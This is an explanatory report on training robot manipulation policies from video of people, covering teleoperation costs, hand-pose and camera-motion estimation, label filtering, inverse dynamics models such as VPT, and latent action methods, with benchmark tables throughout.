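# Training Robots on Internet Video of People, and What It Means for Forecasts of Physical AI

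## Why train a robot on video of people?

Learning from human video is a branch of robotics in which researchers train a robot's controller partly on recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as cooking or assembling parts. The controller, or policy, is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Most policies of the past few years were trained on recordings of robots. People make these recordings by steering a robot through a task repeatedly, which is slow and expensive. Video of people is far more plentiful and covers far more tasks, objects and places, but it lacks much of the information in a robot's own recordings, and most of the research tries to make up for what is missing.

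### Learning by imitation

The standard way to train a policy is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, a person demonstrates a task many times and the model learns to reproduce the demonstrations. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) describes a training example as the camera images at one instant, the robot's state at that instant (its joint positions, for example), and the movement that came next. The model predicts the movement from the images and the state, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded movements. At 30 recorded instants a second, a one-minute demonstration yields 1,800 examples.

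An action label records which movement the robot was commanded to make, and this method depends on those labels. A policy π assigns a probability to each possible movement a, given the camera images o, the robot's state s and a written instruction l. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of training as maximizing the sum of log π(a | o, s, l) over all recorded moments. The symbol a usually stands for a short run of future movements, called an "action chunk". Predicting whole chunks limits how much small errors accumulate, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). For a simple robot arm, a chunk might describe the path of the end effector (the gripper or hand at the end of the arm) and when it opens and closes. For a robot hand, it includes the angle of every finger joint.

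A video of a person supplies o, and a caption can supply l. The robot's state and the action label are missing.

### Why robot recordings are scarce

Action labels usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with hand controls while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and commands. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the equipment operators use. Some move a small replica of the robot's arm, and the real arm copies it joint by joint. Others hold virtual-reality controllers, and software converts the controllers' motion into joint commands. Others wear gloves or an exoskeleton. The main advantage of teleoperation is that the labels come from the robot that will use them, so every recorded movement is one the robot can make, with its real delays and friction.

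Recording data with that fidelity requires an operator and a robot for every hour, plus maintenance and a prepared scene that someone must reset after each attempt. Even ALOHA, a two-armed rig designed to be cheap, costs about $20,000 per station, according to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an experimental comparison of human video with robot data. Output therefore grows only as fast as the number of robots and staff. For DROID, a widely used public collection, 50 people recorded 350 hours over twelve months, an average of seven hours each. AgiBot World reached 2,976 hours with 100 robots.

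Teleoperated examples also have faults. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, so they handle delicate objects clumsily, and Potter believes only a fraction of what they record is useful. Robot arms also move slowly and stand idle between motions. In samples of 100 hours each, Ma and colleagues counted about 8,000 separate movement sequences in robot data and about 45,000 in first-person video of people. Robots mostly stay at a workstation while their operators work through a list of tasks, so the same surroundings and motions recur.

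Developers of language models started with far more data than robot developers have. People had already written the text, and it needs no separate labeling because the model learns by predicting the next word, and the text already contains the correct answer. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot recordings total roughly 20,000 hours, which one camera running day and night could record in a little over two years. Some published totals are higher, such as about 35,000 hours for the data behind the model Being-H0.5, but they include simulated robots. Companies also have private recordings. Kadam and Parsa give about 10,000 hours for π0, a policy from the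 company Physical Intelligence, and about 20,000 for a more recent one, LingBot-VLA.

Hours cannot be converted to tokens, so these figures do not give an exact ratio. They do show a difference in kind, because the text already existed and could be collected, while robot data exists only where somebody has paid to make it.

### Four sources under one name

Whether human video changes that situation depends on which video one means. The phrase covers at least four sources.

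| Source | How it comes about | What it holds besides pictures | Internet video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped video | People film for their own reasons; researchers gather the clips later | Sound, titles or captions at most | Yes |
| Commissioned video | A company or laboratory recruits people to wear cameras at home or at work | Sometimes camera calibration or a description of the task | No |
| Tracked recordings | People wear gloves, trackers or a headset that follows their hands | Positions of the hands, and often of the camera, in 3D | No |
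| Hand-held grippers | People do tasks with a robot-style gripper that carries a camera | The gripper's path and how far it is open | No |

Scraped video includes the instructional YouTube clips in the HowTo100M collection. Much online footage shows people from the outside, but some is egocentric, meaning that the person doing the activity wears the camera. HumanNet, a million-hour collection that Ma and colleagues say was curated from the web, is mostly egocentric.

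Commissioned video is nearly always first-person. Egocentric-100K comes from 14,228 factory workers wearing head-mounted glasses, and the humanoid-robot company Figure pretrains its policies on first-person video from real homes, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). This video costs far less per hour than teleoperation, but someone still has to organise the recording of every hour.

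Tracked recordings contain much more information than ordinary video. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a demonstrator wears Meta's Aria glasses, which provide the camera's position and the 3D pose of the hands along with the pictures. Gloves with sensors keep measuring the fingers when an object hides them, but Ye and colleagues note that the gloves need calibration for each hand and can interfere with a natural grasp.

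Hand-held grippers produce the human data closest to robot data. Researchers call these devices UMI, after the Universal Manipulation Interface of 2024. Software uses a camera and a motion sensor on the gripper to compute its position and orientation throughout the task. A robot with a similar gripper can follow the same path once a controller works out the joint movements. However, as *EgoLive* (2026) points out, such systems are hard to adapt to robot hands with many joints, whereas a worn camera records the human hand moving naturally.

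Scraped and commissioned video are unlabelled, meaning they include no measurements of how the hands moved. Researchers can estimate the movements with software afterwards, but the resulting pseudo-labels inherit the software's errors. A robot that learned from tracked recordings or hand-held grippers is therefore weak evidence that robots can learn from plain video. Success with commissioned video is better evidence, but it does not show that existing internet footage will work. Only scraped video resembles the text that language models were trained on, and headline totals often don't separate it from other kinds of data. For example, GR00T N1.7, a policy from the chip maker NVIDIA, used 20,000 hours of "human video" from a collection called EgoScale, which Ma and colleagues list as an aggregation of other releases.

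### Three obstacles

*Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties of using such video, three of which recur throughout the field.

Videos of people lack action labels, which record the commands a robot would need to make the same movements. A video of someone folding a towel shows the cloth moving, but not those commands. Annotators cannot simply add them later, because many human movements have no direct equivalent in a given robot's commands. It can also be unclear from video what the person caused. For example, a curtain may move because a hand brushed it or because a window is open.

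**A different body.** Roboticists use the word "embodiment" for the particular body that a policy controls. Human hands have five fingers and many joints, while many robots have a two-fingered gripper. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, add that a camera on a person's head and a camera on a robot view the same task from different positions. The surroundings may differ too. McCarthy and colleagues give certain factory tasks as an example of work that internet video may cover poorly.

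Video does not directly record force or touch, such as how hard a hand grips or whether an object slips. Resting a hand on a jar lid can look identical to pressing down hard on it. Wang and colleagues note that images alone cannot fully determine the forces a task requires.

Video can still be useful because it can show a robot how to combine motions covered by its own data. Suppose a set of robot recordings contains elementary motions, such as grasping and lifting, but no towel folding, and a video collection contains plenty of towel folding. McCarthy and colleagues argue that together the two hold most of the information the robot needs, because the robot data covers how to carry out each motion and the video covers which motions to make and in what order. They acknowledge that this assumes the robot's body is enough like a person's to do the job in a similar way, and that the videos cover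 the job. The argument also assumes that the robot recordings contain the right elementary motions, which seems least likely for tasks that people do largely by feel.

### From visual features to whole policies

Early systems such as R3M and MVP, from around 2022, used large collections of human video only to train a visual encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a compact set of features. An encoder outputs no movements, so the video's missing action labels weren't needed. A policy then learned how to move from robot demonstrations alone, with those features as its input. McCarthy and colleagues cite R3M as evidence that a policy with such an encoder can learn from fewer robot demonstrations.

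Researchers have since turned to methods that extract information about movement from the video itself. Feng and colleagues sort these methods into four groups. Some learn a code for what changed between two frames (a latent action) and use it in place of an action label. Some predict future frames. Some track points or objects in the two-dimensional image, and others reconstruct the hands in three dimensions so that a robot can follow their path. Researchers still use visual encoders, but these now learn from movement as well. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) describes one trained on 32,041 hours of human video annotated with hand motion.

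### Teaching a robot to fold a towel

Two kinds of policy now absorb most of this data, and the instruction "fold the towel" brings out how they differ.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a model trained on images and text, so it can pick out a towel in a picture and connect it with the word before it has controlled anything. Developers then train it to output movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023. Kadam and Parsa describe physics as the weak point. In the basic design, a VLA learns how cloth sags or bunches up only from the robot actions in its data. Human video can contribute once software has turned it into pseudo-labels or latent actions.

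A world-action model (WAM) begins as a video generator, which has already learned from footage how scenes change over time. It predicts future frames and movements together, such as roughly how the towel will look as one corner crosses to the other and the arm motion that goes with it. In the notation used earlier, a VLA models π(a | o, s, l), and a WAM models p(O, a | o, l), where O stands for the future frames. Ordinary video contains its own future frames, so it can train a WAM to predict O without action labels. But WAMs tend to be weaker than VLAs at following instructions and reasoning, and video generators take a lot of compute to run. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that the developers of one WAM, Fast-WAM, tested it on real towels. Some VLAs now predict future images too, so the distinction between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear.

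Developers train both kinds in stages. Pretraining, which uses most of the human video, exposes the model to as many scenes, objects and activities as possible. An optional middle stage, mid-training, adapts the model to robots, often with recordings of teleoperated robots doing many tasks. Post-training then fits the model to the target robot and task, in this case with demonstrations of that robot folding towels. *SALA* (2026) used 2,678 hours of human video for pretraining, then one pass through 888 hours of teleoperation, and finally 30,000 training steps on each task. Ma and colleagues used 100 robot demonstrations per task in post-training. Ye and colleagues describe clothes-folding experiments in which adding expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while human corrections at the moments when the robot went wrong kept improving its performance.

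Human video usually replaces only part of the teleoperation, and the last stage of training still uses data from the robot. *HumanEgo* is an exception. Its policy learned to control two robot arms from minutes of human demonstrations, with a virtual gripper drawn over the person's arm in each frame. The experiment shows that a robot can sometimes learn without teleoperation, but not whether it could have learned the same tasks from YouTube, because the demonstrations came from glasses that tracked the wearer's hands.

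## How are a person's movements recovered from ordinary video?

The pseudo-labels that software estimates from video of people's hands usually contain the path of each wrist through space and some description of the fingers. In first-person video, the camera moves with the head while the hands move in front of it, so the software has to separate the two motions. The head's motion is harder to estimate than the hands'.

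### From a clip to a wrist path

The first step is to find clips of people using their hands. In *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled a million-hour collection of the same name by expanding a short list of search terms, gathering videos from video platforms, search engines and existing datasets, and adding some recordings of their own. Software then removed near-duplicates and clips with severe blur, heavily blocked views or no meaningful activity. It also split long videos wherever the scene changed, to keep unrelated activities out of the same example.

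The next step is hand-pose estimation, in which a neural network estimates the 3D positions of 21 keypoints in each frame (the wrist and four points along each finger and the thumb). Many programs do this by fitting MANO, a standard digital model of the hand with 15 joints that bend and ten numbers that set its shape. *InfiniHand* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name, trained on more than 10,000 hours of first-person video. In outline, the program marks the pixels belonging to each hand and crops the image around them. From the crop it estimates how each joint is bent, where the joints appear in the image, and how far the wrist is from the camera. It then keeps that distance fixed and shifts the 3D hand sideways and up or down until its joints line up with those in the image, which gives the wrist's position relative to the camera.

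Most programs find the camera's own motion with simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The software tracks fixed details in the scene, such as the corner of a table, from frame to frame and calculates how the camera must have moved for them to shift as they did. Deng and Zhou apply it only to first-person clips that are steady enough and contain enough parallax, the shift of near objects against far ones when a camera changes position. A camera that only turns on the spot produces no parallax, so distance can't be calculated from the shifts.

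The last step combines the two estimates. Let p_C(t) be the wrist's position in the camera's coordinates at time t. Let R(t) be the camera's orientation and u(t) its position, both measured in a fixed "world" frame, which is often just the camera's pose in the first frame. The wrist's position in the world is then

p_W(t) = R(t) p_C(t) + u(t).

The same equation turned round expresses the wrist in the camera's frame:

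p_C(t) = R(t)ᵀ (p_W(t) − u(t)),

where Rᵀ is the rotation that undoes R. Roboticists usually pack position and orientation into one matrix T and write T_CE(t) = T_WC(t)⁻¹ T_WE(t), with E for the end effector (here the wrist), C for the camera and W for the world.

### What a head turn does to the label

Suppose a person wearing a head-mounted camera rests one hand on a table, 50 cm straight ahead of the camera. If we ignore height and write positions as (right, forward) in centimeters, the hand is at (0, 50). The person then turns their head about 37° to the left without moving the hand. In world coordinates, the camera's "right" now points along (0.8, 0.6) and its "forward" along (−0.6, 0.8). Along these directions, the hand is 0.6 × 50 = 30 cm to the right and 0.8 × 50 = 40 cm ahead, at (30, 40).

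Software that ignored the camera's motion would record the wrist moving 30 cm to the right and 10 cm back toward the wearer. A robot that learned from this label would sweep its arm across the table when it should have kept still. Correcting for the camera's rotation puts the hand back at (0, 50), since 0.8 × 30 − 0.6 × 40 = 0 and 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. But an error of 8° in the estimated angle would displace the hand by about 7 cm.

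Teams record the corrected path differently. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) records each wrist pose relative to the wrist's pose at the start of the action chunk, W(0)⁻¹ W(t), with both poses in the world frame. A resting hand therefore gets the label "no movement" even if the head moves. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses each pose in the camera's frame at that moment, so the label always matches the picture, but a resting hand's coordinates change when the head turns. The two conventions agree when the head is still, and Open-HumanWAM's filters discard frames in which the camera has moved or turned too far since the start of the chunk.

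### Throwing out bad labels

*Open-HumanWAM* documents its filtering in detail. Three filters and a final selection cut the collection from about 104,000 hours to 50,000, about four fifths of which are first-person internet video from HumanNet.

One filter checks that the hands are visible. It uses the camera's calibration to project each estimated 3D wrist position into the image, then tests whether that position falls inside the frame. If only one hand is in view, the filter keeps the clip, but the model receives no training signal for the other hand. Internet footage needs a further check, because often only a few fingertips show at the edge of the picture, or the hand is so close to the lens that it hides what it is doing. The filter identifies these cases from the hand's estimated depth and the size and location of the hand region in the image.

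A second filter detects jumps. Real wrists accelerate smoothly, so a 20 cm move between neighboring frames is almost certainly a tracking error. The software compares each path with a smoothed copy of itself and measures acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the change in position and orientation between frames. It checks the camera's path separately. If any measure exceeds its threshold, the software cuts those frames and keeps the footage on either side as separate clips.

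The third filter removes idle time. Footage of a person waiting for a kettle to boil would otherwise add thousands of examples in which the right action is to do nothing. The filter slides a window of 32 frames, about one second, along the clip and marks the window inactive if the wrists barely move. It then trims inactive stretches from both ends and drops any chunk in which fewer than 70% of the windows are active.

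The three filters catch implausible or useless labels, but they miss a wrong path that is smooth and in view, such as one that is uniformly 15% too long.

### Why the sources must share axes

Datasets also use different coordinate conventions. In EgoVerse, a shared collection of first-person demonstrations, the camera's y axis points down and its z axis points forward. In *Open-HumanWAM*, y points up and z points backward. A hand 10 cm below the lens and 50 cm in front of it is at (0, 10, 50) in EgoVerse and (0, −10, −50) in *Open-HumanWAM*. Training a model on both without conversion would pair similar images with opposite vertical and forward movements.

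The camera conversion flips the sign of two axes. For the wrist, *Open-HumanWAM* defines one axis pointing from the wrist to the middle knuckle, a second pointing toward the thumb at right angles to the first, and a third perpendicular to both. For each source, one fixed rotation per hand converts the wrist axes to these. The project reduces the fingers to one number, the gap between the thumb and index fingertips, scaled from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). An action is then 16 numbers, eight for each hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for openness. Fitting human fingers to a robot hand with many joints takes much more work.

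To test how much the shared axes matter, the team mixed 1,000 hours of video from four sources: 593.7 hours from EgoSuite-Open100K, 250 from HumanNet, 114.5 from EgoDex and 41.8 from EgoVerse. They pretrained one model on the aligned labels and another on the raw ones, with the same clips, captions and training schedule. They then trained both models on 50 robot demonstrations for each of the 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

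| Test conditions | Raw labels | Aligned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenes as the robot demonstrations | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| New backgrounds and table textures | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Full randomization (also clutter, lighting and table height) | 18.0% | 26.4% |

Under full randomization, alignment raised the success rate by nearly half. Each figure comes from 2,500 trials, so the chance error is about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. The aligned model also did better at every stage of pretraining that the team evaluated. It predicted actions more accurately than the other model and video about as well, as one would expect if the labels caused the improvement.

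The raw labels were still better than no human video. The test provides limited evidence about internet footage for two reasons. The team changed the camera frame and the wrist axes together, so the result doesn't show how much each change mattered. Also, only a quarter of the hours came from HumanNet, where software had estimated the labels from single-camera internet video.

### How accurate the estimates are

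Researchers measure accuracy on recordings in which instruments tracked the hands independently. They report two kinds of error. To compute finger error, they shift, turn and resize the estimated hand in each frame to fit the true one as closely as possible, then average the remaining distance over the joints. This measures only whether the fingers are bent correctly. To compute path error, they fit the whole clip at once, so any drift in the hand's estimated position remains in the score.

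| Software | Test recordings | Finger error | Path error | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniHand | ARCTIC (laboratory) | 6 mm | 22 mm | Ren and colleagues |
| InfiniHand | HOT3D (research glasses and headset) | 8 mm | 26 mm | Ren and colleagues |
| DewHand | HOT3D | 7 mm | 36 mm | Suzuki and colleagues |
| DewHand | HoloAssist (a headset absent from its training) | 12 mm | 53 mm | Suzuki and colleagues |
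| HaWoR | ACE-Data-0 (furnished home scenes) | 14 mm | 102 mm | *ACE-Data-0* |
| Dyn-HaMR | ACE-Data-0 | 19 mm | 98 mm | *ACE-Data-0* |

The papers use different clips and fitting rules, so rows from different papers are only roughly comparable. Even so, finger error is around a centimeter, while path error is several times larger and grows as conditions become less familiar.

*DewHand* (Suzuki, Ikehata and colleagues, 2026) estimates the motion of the hands and camera together instead of combining two separate estimates. On HOT3D, its average error in the camera's orientation was 1.7°, compared with 4.6° to 8.3° for the other systems tested. An error of 1.7° would misplace the hand in the earlier example, 50 cm away, by about 1.5 cm, while the other systems' errors would misplace it by 4 to 7 cm. Without the part of the training that taught DewHand the camera's motion, its path error rose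 from 36 to 42 mm, but its finger error hardly changed.

The results for homes come from *ACE-Data-0* (2026), which recorded people doing household tasks in furnished rooms fitted with motion-capture cameras. The path errors of about 10 cm remained even after the evaluators corrected each clip's overall scale. A different program, using a fixed camera in the same rooms, had a path error of 6.3 cm, which also suggests that head motion causes much of the error.

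HaWoR and Dyn-HaMR date from 2025, and newer software should do better, but it would probably also fall short of its published scores in an ordinary kitchen. HaWoR's wrist error in the home recordings was more than twice the 46 mm that Suzuki and colleagues measured on five-second laboratory clips from HOT3D, with the same kind of scale correction. Longer recordings give drift more time to build up, which may explain some of the gap.

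How much this matters depends on the task. A 5 cm error would ruin training data for plugging in a charger, but it may do little harm when the robot is learning to reach for the far corner of a towel. Slow drift also matters less than its total size would imply, because a policy learns from action chunks that typically last about a second, and a path that drifts 5 cm over a minute drifts far less within one chunk. Sudden errors do more damage, so the jump filter is worth having.

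### Where single-camera estimates fail

Hands often disappear from view because objects cover the fingers, one hand covers the other, or the wearer looks up. The visible evidence then fits many possible movements, and a program trained to give a single answer tends to give their average, which may be a movement nobody would make. DewHand instead generates several plausible paths. These differed by 24 mm on average where the software had not detected the hand and by 9 mm where it had, so the spread could help flag doubtful labels. On clips where more than half the frames had no detected hand, DewHand's error was 71 mm, compared with 134 mm for the next best program.

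Fast movement blurs the hand, and when the head turns quickly, successive frames share few details that SLAM can use. Ren and colleagues list rapid changes of viewpoint, severe occlusion and hands that move in and out of view among InfiniHand's remaining weaknesses. They attribute these partly to a shortage of accurately labeled recordings of vigorous two-handed movement.

Unknown scale is a more basic problem. If a room and everything in it were twice as large, and the camera moved twice as far, the video would look exactly the same. Software must therefore estimate the true size from what it has learned about the sizes of familiar things, including hands. On HOT3D, DewHand estimated the length of the camera's path to within 10% on 66% of clips, while two SLAM systems did so on about 25%. A 10% error turns a 60 cm reach into 54 or 66 cm. Ren and colleagues also warn that the estimated scale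 can drift during a recording. Some training labels for hand-tracking software were estimated from single-camera video, and their drift carries over into the software trained on them.

The lens used to film an internet video is usually unknown too. An object of width W at distance Z covers w = fW/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, so the software calculates the distance as Z = fW/w. If it assumes a focal length 20% too long, it places the hand 20% too far away. Wide-angle lenses also bend the image near its edges, and *ACE-Data-0* notes that the hands are often there. Both new programs try to work without calibration. InfiniHand estimates the lens properties from the video, and DewHand needs no lens information as input.

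Errors in depth are easy to overlook, because a digital hand drawn over the video can cover the real one perfectly while being several centimeters too near or too far. *StereoHand* (2026) therefore also shows its results from above. To reduce these errors, it uses two cameras a known distance apart, so that geometry determines the scale. *EgoLive* uses such a pair on a head-mounted device, with a motion sensor to help track the camera. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), which introduces another stereo collection, says that footage from typical single-lens consumer cameras "does not support metric 3D reconstruction". DewHand's results suggest this is too strong for short clips from good devices, but they don't show that it is wrong for an old YouTube video from an unidentified camera. Stereo cameras can improve new recordings but can't help with existing single-lens footage.

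### Comparison with headset recordings

*EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had people wear Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracked their hands as it recorded them doing 194 kinds of tabletop task, from tying shoelaces to dealing cards. The dataset has 829 hours of video with about 338,000 demonstrations. Thirty times a second, the headset stored the camera's pose and the position and orientation of 25 joints in each hand. It observed the hands with several cameras whose lenses and positions were known, and it ran SLAM as it recorded, so most of the difficulties of scale and lens calibration never arose.

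Each joint also comes with a confidence value between 0 and 1, where 0 means the joint was completely hidden. Internet video has no such values recorded during filming, so researchers have to work out afterwards which labels to distrust.

Hoque and colleagues point out that the hand positions in headset labels are still a model's estimates, which can be wrong during very fast motion or heavy occlusion, such as when folding a towel. Headsets also make errors in tracking their own position. In *Apple vs. Meta*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 and found that error over short movements was mostly below 1 cm, but that absolute position could be off by more than 10 cm in difficult conditions. For short action chunks, the error over short movements is more relevant.

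EgoDex is precise but lacks variety, since it contains only tabletop scenes. Zheng and colleagues used both kinds of data. Most of their 20,854 hours came from recordings in homes, factories, shops and schools, with labels from standard SLAM and hand-pose software. They call these labels noisy, and added all 829 hours of EgoDex, about 4% of the total, to provide more precise data.

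## Can actions be inferred when nobody has labelled them?

Hand-tracking software replaces missing action labels by estimating where the hands went. Two other methods use changes between video frames. An inverse dynamics model learns from a small set of recordings with known actions, then labels a much larger set of videos. A latent action model starts with no labels and learns its own code for the changes. Researchers later use robot recordings to connect what the policy learned from these codes to real commands.

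### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what someone will do next. Given a picture of a person at a kitchen counter, a policy has to predict whether they will reach for the knife or the kettle. The inverse dynamics model also receives the later frames, which show the hand on the kettle.

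*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to train a policy to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. Training minimized −log p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), where a_t is the player's action at time t and o_1 to o_T are all the frames in the clip. On recordings not used in training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

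The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They filtered out footage from other game modes and footage with logos or players' faces on the screen, which left about 70,000 hours for the inverse dynamics model to label. They trained a policy on these pseudo-labels by behavioral cloning, giving it only the frames up to time t because a player cannot see future frames.

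The resulting policy could slowly chop down trees and make simple items. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training on recordings of people building houses, it also made stone tools, but only if it had first trained on the full 70,000 hours. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The final version obtained a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people given the same goal. A policy trained from scratch with reinforcement learning never even learned to collect logs reliably.

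This depended very little on the size of the labelled set. In a smaller test, training the inverse dynamics model on more than 100 hours of labelled data barely improved the policies, and the team estimates that the labelled data it needed cost about $2,000.

### Why a keyboard is easier than a body

Minecraft avoids most of the problems that robots present. The policy used the same keyboard-and-mouse controls as people, so it could issue any key press the model recovered from a video. The paid players' screens also looked much like those in the internet videos, so what the model learned from the players applied to the videos. A key press has much the same effect each time, and the result usually appears on the screen.

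Video of a person chopping an onion contains no commands that a robot could copy. Researchers can train an inverse dynamics model on recordings of a robot to infer its commands from video, but the model learns how robot arms look when they move, and the internet videos show human arms. The method therefore seems better suited to unlabelled video of the same robot than to video of people. *Video PreTraining* is good evidence that a policy can learn from internet video once the video has accurate action labels, but it doesn't show how to get those labels from video of a different body.

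### Learning a code for what changed

Latent actions avoid the need for labels at the start. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced a method called LAPO, which trains two networks together. An encoder E receives two successive frames and produces a code z_t. A decoder D receives only the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the second frame:

z_t = E(o_t, o_{t+1}),  ô_{t+1} = D(o_t, z_t),  loss = ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖².

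The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. If the code were large enough, the encoder could copy the whole second frame into it and the decoder could copy it back out, so the loss would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. The code therefore has to be small. LAPO replaces each code with the nearest entry in a short learned list, a technique called vector quantization. Other methods keep the code continuous but add noise or penalize the amount of information it carries. Since the decoder already has the first frame, the most efficient use of a small code is to describe the change between the frames. In a simple game, the player's action causes most of that change.

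*Segment to Focus* (2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages. Researchers first train the encoder and decoder on unlabelled video. They then use the encoder to assign a code to every transition in the video, and train a policy to predict the code from the current frame. Finally, they use a small set of recordings with real actions to train another network to convert codes into commands. Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on 16 video games. With only about 200 labelled transitions, its policies did better than ordinary reinforcement learning after 4 million steps of play.

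### A toy example

A tiny video shows why this works and how it fails. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho et al., 2026) used a grid of 4 × 4 pixels. A square moves up, down, left or right within the top three rows, while each pixel in the bottom row flickers at random between brightness 0 and σ. Suppose the square has brightness 1, the four moves are equally likely, and the code can take only four values.

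If the code records the direction, the decoder places the square exactly. Its best prediction for each of the four flickering pixels is σ/2, which is always off by σ/2, so the total squared error is 4 × (σ/2)² = σ². If the code instead records two of the flickering pixels, that error halves to σ²/2, but the decoder has no information about where the square went. Its best prediction is then a brightness of 1/4 in each of the four possible cells, which adds an error of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75.

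When σ = 1, recording the direction gives an error of 1 and recording the flicker gives 1.25, so training favors the direction. When σ = 2, the errors are 4 and 2.75, so training favors the flicker and the code ignores the square. The loss doesn't distinguish actions from other changes, so the code records whatever reduces the pixel error most.

In the actual experiment, the square followed a fixed path, so the decoder could predict its next move from the first frame alone. Recording the direction in the code therefore didn't improve the prediction, and the standard model's codes captured more of the flicker as it grew brighter. Many human actions are also partly predictable. If a frame shows a hand closing on a door handle, the decoder can largely predict what comes next, which leaves more of the code free to record other changes.

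The method can work in principle. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves that a modified version of LAPO's objective identifies suitable action codes under certain conditions. It is unclear how far real video departs from conditions in which actions explain most of the change.

### From games to robots

*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) traces the method's early history. After LAPO, Genie (2024) used a small set of latent actions to make a video-generating model of games interactive. LAPA, first released the same year, brought the idea to robotics by using latent actions as pseudo-labels to train vision-language-action models.

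LAPO, Genie and LAPA all used vector quantization, which represents actions with a short list of codes, but such a list seems too coarse for hand movements. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize human actions from the codes alone. It was right 23.2% of the time with vector-quantized codes and 71.3% of the time with the team's continuous codes.

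Their latent action model, developed with the Chinese company JD, learned from 23,300 hours of first-person video and represents each transition as 32 numbers. The video came from existing first-person datasets and the team's own recordings, not from ordinary YouTube footage. A hand occupies few pixels, so a pixel loss mostly measures the background. The team therefore added loss terms that compare predicted and real frames in other ways, including by optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving.

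The encoder then labelled about 5,100 hours of cleaned video in which people's hands were visible. A policy network learned to predict these codes from the pictures and instructions. The same network then learned to output robot commands, using 250 hours of recordings from the target robot, an AgiBot G1, followed by 50 demonstrations of each task, so LAPT-Scale has no separate network for converting codes into commands.

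Xiang and colleagues measured what the human video contributed by varying its amount and labels while keeping the robot data fixed. They included codes from DreamDojo, a video-prediction model for robots that learns its codes by reconstructing frames without the extra terms. Each figure below is the success rate over 60 trials, 20 on each of three real-robot tasks.

| Labels on the human video | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
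|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand motion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| DreamDojo codes | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| LAPT-Scale codes | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The rise from 55% to 85% is an increase from 33 to 51 successes, too large to attribute to luck. Extra computing doesn't explain it either, because a policy trained on robot data with the same additional computing reached only 53.3%. The last step, from 80% to 85%, is three more successes and could easily be chance.

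Xiang and colleagues suggest that the fall in the hand-motion row came from tracking errors that accumulated as they added video. But success at handling a cup went from 50% to 100% and then to 40%, while success with headphones fell from 80% to 45% between 1,000 and 3,000 hours of video. These swings suggest that variation between training runs also mattered, so the experiment is weak evidence that hand-motion labels stop helping at larger scales.

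The benefit of the extra loss terms is clearer. In the harder setting of the RoboTwin 2.0 simulation, the success rate was 89.3% with all of them, 77.8% without the optical flow term and 74.2% with none. The predicted frames had almost the same pixel accuracy in all three cases, so pixel accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the codes.

### Using codes to train a world model

*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), also from JD, uses latent actions to train a video predictor that forms part of the policy. The training data includes over 53,000 hours of human video, 11,000 hours of simulation and 8,000 hours of robot recordings. When software can reliably track the hands in a clip, their paths serve as ordinary action labels. Clips where hand positions are missing or unreliable can still contribute through latent actions.

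During pretraining, the video predictor receives the current frame and an instruction, a sequence of codes, or both, and predicts the frames that follow. An instruction such as "pick up the cup" could lead to many different futures, and the codes narrow them down to the one that occurred. Training sometimes withholds the codes so that the predictor can also work without them. The finished policy receives no codes and uses the predictor's internal features, which should reflect how scenes respond to movement.

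The team scored an AgiBot G1 robot by the percentage of subtasks it completed. The full system averaged 75.5% with unfamiliar objects, layouts, backgrounds and lighting. The score fell to 46.8% when the team replaced its predictor with an off-the-shelf one, but this change removed both the codes and the team's video pretraining, so the drop overstates what the codes contributed. When the team kept the pretraining and removed only the codes, the score on familiar desk tasks fell from 92.1% to 87.3%.

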